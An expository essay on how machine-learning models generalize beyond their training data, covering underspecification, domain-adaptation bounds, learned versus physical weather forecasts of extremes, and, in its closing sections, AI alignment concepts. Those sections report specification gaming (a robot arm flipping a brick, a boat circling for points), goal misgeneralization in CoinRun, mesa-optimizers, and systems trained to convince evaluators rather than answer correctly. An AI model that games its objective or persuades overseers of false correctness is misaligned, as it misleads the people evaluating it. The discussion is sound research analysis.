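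Maximizing the margin on the training inputs can produce wrong labels on other inputs. Suppose the correct label in the two-feature example is the sign of x₁, and the training inputs are again (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Equal positive weights give the largest margin, but they give a negative sum for the input (1, −2), whose correct label is positive. As the weights grow during training, the sum becomes more negative, so the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label while its training loss keeps falling.

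### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from D. They distinguish this from cases in which the wrong model predicts the data better than the intended one. In one such case, doctors had drawn on the skin with surgical ink around lesions they thought cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. Because the ink helped to predict the labels, one would expect every well-trained network to use it. When a procedure is underspecified, one of the equally good models can behave as intended, but the procedure may return another.

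D'Amour and colleagues' genetics study is close to the two-feature example. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the weighted effects of many genetic variants. Many variants fall into groups so strongly correlated that it hardly matters which member the score uses. Using data from the UK Biobank, they built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from these groups. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British. A score's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

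For image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 30 of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. Copies of the same network differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which contains images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table shows the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

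| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed more than ten times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict which copies would do better on distorted ones.

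But the spread between copies is small compared with the fall in average accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between copies, so most of the failure was common to all of them. Some of it may be due to lost detail, since these were the most severe distortions in the benchmark. Some may also come from ties that every run resolved in the same way. In the two-feature example, every run from (0, 0) ends at weights (0.5, 0.5) and makes the same mistake on the input (1, 0), although the weights (1, 0) satisfy the objective equally well. Disagreement between runs therefore reveals only some of what the objective leaves open. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call their method conservative, because changing the seed explores only some of the tied models.

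They found similar differences in other fields. Ten networks for detecting eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance differed on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. In another test, 100 versions of a language model that scored how similar two sentences were had nearly the same accuracy but varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

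Ties can show up without any new data. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but common methods for explaining a decision, such as a refused loan, often gave conflicting accounts from one network to another of which features mattered. One such method measures how the output would change if a feature changed slightly by itself. It gives different answers for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), because neither feature ever changes by itself in the training data.

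In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of model on the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict survival after ten years. Doctors expect that, all else equal, a more advanced stage never improves the outlook. Both models violated this expectation, in different ways. The researchers then surveyed clinicians about which features should only ever raise or only ever lower the chance of survival, and added the answers to one of the models as constraints. That model predicted as well as before. The data therefore gave little reason to prefer the implausible model, and the clinicians supplied a condition that was missing from the objective.

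### A bound for changed distributions

Statistical learning theory's guarantees cover new examples only if they come from D, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Any guarantee for a different distribution needs a further assumption about how that distribution is related to D.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such an assumption has to cover. Let h be a classifier from some family. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, they proved that

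error of h on new inputs ≤ error of h on old inputs + Δ + λ.

The term Δ measures how much the old and new inputs differ with respect to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones, and Δ is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of error on old inputs and error on new inputs that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

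To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On new inputs, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most Δ more than their disagreement rate on old inputs. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

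Training makes the first term small. Estimating Δ requires a sample of the new inputs, but no labels. Nobody can estimate λ from the training data, because it depends on the correct labels for the new inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable". Anyone who had enough of those labels could measure the error directly and wouldn't need the bound.

In the two-feature example, let the label again be the sign of x₁, and let the new inputs be (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The classifier with weights (1, 0) is correct on every old and new input, so λ is 0. But it agrees with the classifier with weights (0, 1) on every old input and disagrees with it on every new one, so Δ is 1. The bound therefore only guarantees an error of at most 100 per cent, and the classifier with weights (0, 1) does get every new input wrong.

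Δ can also be small while λ is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place points at equal distances along a line and assign them alternately to the new and the old distribution. Old points are labelled 0 and new points 1. Every classifier in the family labels points 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. With 100 points of each kind, Δ is only 0.01, because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal numbers of old and new points, but λ is 0.99. A classifier that learns from the old points alone labels everything 0 and gets every new point wrong.

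They proved that, without labels for the new inputs, neither a small Δ alone nor a small λ alone is enough for any learning algorithm to do well on them. This holds even if the correct label for any given input never changes. Researchers who work on changing distributions often make that assumption, but it helps little when the new inputs don't occur in the training data.

Under stronger assumptions, *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) derives a guarantee for some inputs that never occur in the training distribution. The guarantee requires, among other things, that the classes form separate, connected groups, which is partly an assumption about unlabelled data. Similarly, an engineer who uses y′ = −y at t = 10, beyond the range of the measurements, has to assume that the same law still holds there.

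### Simulations can fit the same record too

This problem is arguably not special to machine learning. Many simulations have parameters that modellers adjust until the output matches measurements, and very different settings may match them equally well. The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this equifinality. Oreskes and colleagues raised the same problem for groundwater models fitted to readings from wells.

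D'Amour and colleagues supply a good example themselves. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − I/τ,  dR/dt = I/τ.

Here β is the transmission rate and τ is the average duration of an infection. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/τ. We can estimate that difference from early case numbers, but not β and τ separately.

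Early growth in infections of about 10 per cent a day fits an illness that lasts ten days with β = 0.2 and one that lasts two days with β = 0.6 equally well. At the epidemic's peak, about 15 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their initial guess for the illness's duration, τ. They had generated the data from the model's own equations, so different parameter values fitted the early data equally well even though the model was correct.

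The objection is right that different parameter values can fit the same data equally well, but that tie arises before the simulation starts. Once someone has chosen β, τ and the starting numbers, the equations form a well-posed problem, and an engineer can verify that the program solves it. Validation tests whether β and τ are right. With a neural network, fitting produces the entire model and leaves no separate problem with a single correct solution to check.

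It is also easier to find out which ties matter in the epidemic model than in a network. Each parameter refers to something that can be studied outside the record of cases. Doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, and researchers can survey how many people they meet. D'Amour and colleagues note that the epidemiologists whose models informed policy used such evidence. Because there are only two parameters, a modeller can also run every plausible pair and report the range of forecasts. In all those forecasts, the epidemic peaks as people who can catch the disease become scarce. A network's individual weights usually don't correspond to anything that could be measured separately, and there are millions of them, so nobody can try every combination that fits.

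These advantages depend on how much trusted theory a simulation contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, agent-based simulations in the social sciences imitate the behaviour of many individuals without an established quantitative theory. If such a simulation has dozens of adjustable rules and its only support is that it matches past data, a modeller has little more reason to trust it in new conditions than to trust a network with the same record.

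## How do equation-based and learned weather forecasts compare beyond the record?

Meteorologists now use both equation-based and learned models to forecast the weather, which allows a direct comparison. An equation-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and solves equations for air flow, heat and moisture. A leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A learned model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes a similar starting state, uses a neural network to produce the state six hours later, and feeds that output back in to forecast further ahead.

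Nobody gives the network the equations, but its training data depend on them. The data usually come from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines a physical model with observations. Most learned models also need a starting state that a physical model helped to produce. The training loss is often the squared error over several decades of past weather.

### Hurricane forecasts

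*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 30 per cent more accurately at five days than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The model had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Part of the gap on tracks exists because the Center's forecasters deliberately accept some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden shifts that would disrupt evacuation decisions.

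Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its average track error at five days was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the average of the IFS ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting states. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain of about a day. Conventional models still help forecast storm strength. The Hurricane Center's blend of models beat WeatherNext Cyclones at long lead times, and combining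 the two gave better forecasts than the blend alone.

### Why squared error rewards a blur

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike cell A or cell B of a forecast grid, and the wind will be 100 in the cell it strikes and 0 in the other. A forecast of 100 in A and 0 in B is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 100 in both cells, for a total squared error of 20,000, so its expected squared error is 10,000. A forecast of 50 in both cells is always wrong by 50 in each, for a total squared error of 5,000. No other forecast has a lower expected squared error, because 50 is the mean wind in each cell. But winds of 50 in both cells cannot happen, and anyone relying on this forecast would prepare for a moderate wind instead of a possible 100.

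Meteorologists call this the double penalty, since a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it is missing and where it wrongly appears. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, put it in a general form. Let a weather pattern have a natural strength of 1, and let the forecast pattern have strength σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

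σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast at full strength has an error of 0.8, and one shrunk to 0.6 has an error of 0.64. Small patterns are the hardest to predict, so training weakens them the most.

As GraphCast trained, the strength of patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km closely followed their correlation with the truth. In the finished model's five-day forecasts, waves about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy, although the grid points are only about 28 km apart. More training on the same loss would not restore the missing detail, because the forecast that minimizes that loss is itself blurred.

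Their remedy was to change the loss. For patterns of a given size, let a be the forecast strength and b the true strength. The squared error is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − ρ),

and reducing a makes the second term smaller. They replaced ab in that term with the larger of a² and b². With b = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the loss is now lowest at a = 1, so weakening the pattern no longer helps.

Training GraphCast further on the new loss took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. Subich and colleagues report that the model's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The figures use different criteria, since the first marks where the old model has too little variation and the second where the new one has too much. The practical gain is clearer in tropical cyclones. The original model's storms were too weak and weakened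 further at longer lead times, while the retrained model's stayed about as strong as those in the data used to start the forecasts. Errors in storm position hardly changed.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Another remedy is to have the network produce many possible forecasts and to score them as a set. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. A lower score is better. In the storm example, if half the forecasts put the storm in A and half put it in B, the score in each cell is 50 − 25 = 25. If every forecast is 50 in each cell, the score is 50, so the blurred forecast no longer scores best.

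The CRPS scores each cell separately, so it can give a sensible set of forecasts and an impossible one the same score. A set in which half the forecasts show a storm in both cells and half show no storm in either also scores 25 per cell, although neither situation can occur.

DeepMind trained its WeatherNext 2 model on this score, and the model seems to have avoided the impossible combinations. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked whether the model's cyclones combined strong winds with low pressure, a relationship the score does not directly enforce. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83, against −0.88 in the reference data. The network's design may be the reason. Alet and colleagues explain that models of this type vary their forecasts by perturbing the network itself with a short list of random numbers, rather than adding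 separate noise at each point.

Chalumeau and colleagues also found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm locations better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But WeatherNext 2 predicted peak winds that were too weak, whereas those from the IFS were within 10 per cent of the reference on average.

Some of the remaining weakness comes from the data. ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones, so even a network that reproduced it perfectly would be wrong about the real storms. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its three-day forecasts of storm strength were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a high-resolution physical model built for hurricanes.

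### Training without the strongest storms

The blur and the weak winds come from the training objective the designers chose, which alignment researchers would call outer misspecification. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested for a failure of generalization instead, asking in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* whether a network trained only on weaker cyclones could predict the most violent ones.

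The researchers used a model called FourCastNet and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. From one copy of the data, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. To test whether a smaller training set was harmful by itself, they made another copy with a random quarter removed and the strong cyclones kept. Two more copies lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each version, from different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

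| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Storms barely exceeded the strength of those left in the data |
| Strong cyclones removed from one basin | Much better in that basin than with removal everywhere |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals in ERA5. For each kind of training data, the researchers ran five networks from 51 starting states each, for 255 forecasts. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data or the randomly reduced data fell below 970 hectopascals, while those from networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980. In the main test, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted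 that a storm would weaken if it was already stronger at the start than any in their training data.

Ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Sun and colleagues found that all versions forecast global weather about equally well, and that the networks trained without strong cyclones also forecast weaker storms and storm tracks well. Blurring can't explain the difference between versions, because all the networks were trained with the same loss.

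Forecasts of storm tracks probably stayed accurate because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds were still well represented in the training data. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, beat physical models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

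Whether the networks could apply what they learned in one region to another depended on the physics of the storms. The reduced data still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these draw their energy from a different source and have different wind patterns, and training on them didn't help. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean basin did help. For 3 of 13 cyclones in the western Pacific, networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

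Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms were consistent with a physical law. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward pull of a cyclone's low pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, even after training on all the data. The network could therefore forecast strong cyclones from examples without learning a relationship that might have helped it when those examples were missing.

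### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest value in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the European Centre's learned model both predicted more than 50 mm. The European Centre's physical model also forecast the storm well.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) think the networks applied what they had learned from similar storms elsewhere, some with heavier rain. They tested this by training GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The retrained model forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although its wind and pressure forecasts remained good.

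The result shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on data from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the network cannot extrapolate, because the altered data falsely showed storms with the winds and moisture for heavy rain producing only 30 mm. Even a network that had learned a general rule linking moisture to rain, and could extrapolate from it, would have lowered its forecast after this training. Removing the heavy storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers judged retraining GraphCast from scratch too expensive.

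They also found that having examples of extreme rain in the training data was not always enough for a model to predict it. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Smoothing is one likely reason. FuXi, a model that blurs its forecasts more heavily, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The training data were the same for both forecasts, so the rarity of such rain cannot explain the difference.

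### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison on real events outside the historical range. It defined records as the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting every cell and time separately. The paper compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physical run.

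The networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks' forecasts have a soft upper limit near the most extreme values in their training data.

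Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair. A network trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, as in the storm example, and a mean will contain fewer extremes than the single possible outcome that HRES computes in full.

Even a perfect forecast of the mean would have errors that grow with the size of the record. Suppose 90 per cent of the variance in temperature is predictable and the rest is chance, with both parts following bell curves. The hottest days are usually hot partly by chance, and a forecast can't predict that part. For days that turn out 3 standard deviations above normal, the average forecast would be 2.7, and for days 4 standard deviations above normal, it would be 3.6. The shortfall grows from 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations without any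 failure to extrapolate.

However, the same reasoning counts against part of the objection. If HRES were a random draw from the possible outcomes, it would have the same average shortfall on these days, because chance in the run is unrelated to chance in the real weather. But its shortfall was much smaller. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80 per cent of heat records, while a random run would be above it about half the time. So HRES either tends to run hotter than the ensemble or captures something about these events that the ensemble average misses.

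Zhang and colleagues also tried different thresholds for counting a forecast as a record, which should compensate for forecasts that understate extremes. HRES still gave fewer false alarms for the same share of records detected. This result is harder to explain by the difference between a mean and a single run.

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles, or sets of forecasts, on heat records over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every run in the equation-based IFS ensemble. The figure was 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. Zhang and colleagues had expected such learned models to face similar difficulties because they train on the same history, but both models did better than the IFS ensemble on these heat records.

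The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The gap was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the networks missed 50 to 52 per cent of records and the IFS missed 62 to 63 per cent. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and for forecasts three days ahead the IFS gave better probabilities of a record than either network. The study covers only one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

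The findings on heat and on cyclones may be compatible. A record temperature in one place can be ordinary somewhere else, so a network may be able to predict it from examples in other regions, as GraphCast seems to have done for Dubai. In the cyclone experiment, comparable storms from every region were removed from the training data, so the network had no such examples.

### The fitted parts of physical models

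Equation-based forecasts depend on past data too. A global grid is too coarse to represent turbulence or individual clouds, so the models estimate their effects with simplified formulas. Scientists tune the coefficients in these formulas partly to observations, so the coefficients may be wrong in a different climate.

Physical models can also benefit from more fitting. Wessel and colleagues corrected the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical formula, fitted separately to each grid cell using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of heat records in 2022 that exceeded every forecast fell from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the corrected forecasts now predicted nearly 40 per cent too many records three days ahead, so the fitted formula was also unreliable at the extremes.

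A physical model still solves the equations for the motion of the air even where its fitted formulas fail, and those equations hold in storms of any strength. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, keeps them for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network only for processes too small for the grid.

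## Do outer misspecification and inner misgeneralization match validation and verification?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, divide failures of trained models into two kinds. Outer misspecification occurs when the objective rewards something other than what the designers wanted, as squared error does when it rewards a blurred weather forecast. Inner misgeneralization occurs when a model trained on a sound objective competently pursues something else in new situations.

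Outer misspecification matches validation fairly well, because a wrong objective resembles a wrong governing equation, which validation should catch. Inner misgeneralization does not match verification, even though a model that doesn't do what its objective rewards resembles a program that doesn't solve its equation, which verification should catch. The standard counterexample to this second match comes from the video game CoinRun.

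### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game. A program generates the levels, so the network had to learn general skills rather than memorise one route. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reliably reached the coin.

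The researchers then placed the coin at random spots the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

"Go right" and "get the coin" both explain what the agent did in training. On those levels they lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points, so the training reward could not favour either, just as it could not separate the two features that always agreed. Now suppose that a share p of the training levels has a randomly placed coin, and that an agent which only goes right touches such a coin by accident with probability q. An agent that always gets the coin averages 10 points. One that only goes right averages

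10 − 10p(1 − q).

With p = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such mixtures, and 2 per cent of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin much less often, with larger shares helping more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind and varied how far from the end the coin could be. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

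The coin had little, if any, influence on the original agent. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident, and found that their agent touched it slightly more often than that. In the DeepMind version, making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward.

The agent might instead have learned to head for the end wall, which would also look like "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. The system also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

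A model can learn a substitute for the intended goal even when some of the training data contradict it. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers trained it with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse did better in mazes with the cheese placed at random, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

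### The brick turned upside down

Specification gaming, which satisfies an objective as written but not as intended, looks different. In one experiment, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* corrects this slightly, saying that the arm earned a fixed bonus for grasping the brick once its bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Under either reward, the arm learned to collect it by turning the brick over.

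Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour. The upturned brick scores well, while the CoinRun agent standing at the end of the level without the coin scores zero.

The remedies differ too. For the brick, the designers needed a better reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a stronger learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so getting the specification right matters more as algorithms improve. In CoinRun, the reward was already right, and the agents improved when the researchers changed only the levels.

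### What the engineers' checks would find

There are three separate failures here, because training can also simply fail to optimise a sound objective.

| Failure | Does the objective reward what the designers want? | Did training come close to the optimum? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | No | Yes | The boat that circled for points |
| Failed optimisation | Yes | No | The physics-informed network for convection in single precision |
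| Misgeneralization | Yes, on the training distribution | Yes | The CoinRun agent |

Verification can detect failed optimisation, at least when the best possible score is known. The convection network's loss, for example, was far above its known minimum of zero. CoinRun allows a similar check because no agent can earn more than 10 points in a level, and the agent trained on levels with the coin on the right passes it.

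Validation can catch a wrong objective by comparing behaviour with what the designers wanted. Anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing and the bricks weren't stacked. The comparison is harder when people can't easily judge the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at giving correct answers. If the same evaluators had carried out the validation, they would have wrongly concluded that the systems' answers were more often correct.

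The CoinRun agent passes both checks when the tests resemble the training data. It earns close to the maximum reward, and on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end it also does what the designers wanted. Misgeneralization is therefore not a verification failure.

This undermines the engineers' reason for verifying first, which is that they can then blame any remaining disagreement with a sound experiment on the equations or their inputs. Suppose a team applies the same reasoning to CoinRun. They establish that training reached the optimum, see the agent run past a coin, and conclude that the reward must be wrong. They would then rewrite a correct reward.

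Moving the coin tests the agent on a problem that the designers never gave the training procedure. They had it maximize average reward over levels with the coin on the right, and it did. The agent's failure could still be called a verification failure, because the rule "10 points for touching the coin" applies on any level, just as y′ = −y applies at any t. Moving the coin and seeing the agent earn nothing is then like calculating the residual at t = 2, beyond the last collocation point, which exposed the fitted quadratic's error. Such tests are easy to run when the reward is as easy to compute as this one, but somebody has to suspect that the coin's position matters before anyone would think of moving it.

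### Does the model need a goal of its own?

The words "inner" and "outer" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses them in a narrower sense. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, but a neural network might be. If training produces a network that searches in this way, the training procedure and the network are both optimisers, and their objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta".

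"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the training objective and the designers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective. It gives an example similar to the later CoinRun experiments, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, these two goals would lead it to different places.

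On this definition, the CoinRun agent is a case of inner misalignment only if it contains such a search, but we can see that it runs past the coin without knowing whether it contains one. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisers. They define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment but its behaviour still looks goal-directed.

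To make "looks goal-directed" precise, they calculate how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. In the first, the agent is pursuing a reward, and they average the path's probability over possible rewards. In the second, the agent is following a mechanical rule with no goal, and they average over possible rules. The path counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 per cent for one that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

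Shah and colleagues drop the requirement of reinforcement learning as well. Their definition starts from two sets of weights for a model that both do well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model could achieve the intended goal there with a little further training or a different prompt, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It could plainly do the arithmetic, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question first.

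### Competent and incompetent failures

Both 2022 definitions exclude failures in which a model just stops working. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and lost reward at each wrong sphere. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the reward it was losing.

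By this standard, the networks trained without violent cyclones had a failure of capability, since they showed no sign of being able to forecast such storms. An engineer's checks on the training run would miss that failure, just as they miss the CoinRun agent's. The distinction matters more for the possible harm and the remedy than for detection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. Improving its model of the world should make failures of capability rarer, but if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

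### Which situations does the objective cover?

The sharpest disagreement about the terms is over whether an objective includes its training data. A 2020 post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, assumes that it does. On this view, an objective is outer aligned only if every system that performs well in training also performs well in use. With such an objective, a system that behaves badly in use cannot have been optimal in training, so the training procedure must have failed to optimise. Inner failures are then optimisation failures, as the match with verification requires.

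The argument is valid, but under the post's definition CoinRun would count as an outer failure rather than an inner one, because "go right" is optimal on the training levels and bad elsewhere. The post's own example is evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce in an environment without birth control pills. Wanting such pills did not reduce our ancestors' fitness, since there were none. The post therefore calls birth control an outer failure, a mismatch between fitness in the ancestral environment and fitness in the modern one.

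A commenter objected that this definition would make almost any fault that first appears after deployment an outer failure, because no training environment matches the real world exactly. In an update, the author restated the argument to say that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together imply an aligned system. Each of these conditions rules out one of the three failures in the table above.

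In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" tries to do what people want. A footnote explains that such a model does as well as possible on every input it ever encounters. The definition therefore does not depend on the training data. The coin reward is outer aligned in this sense, because a model that earned the maximum reward on every level would fetch the coin wherever it was.

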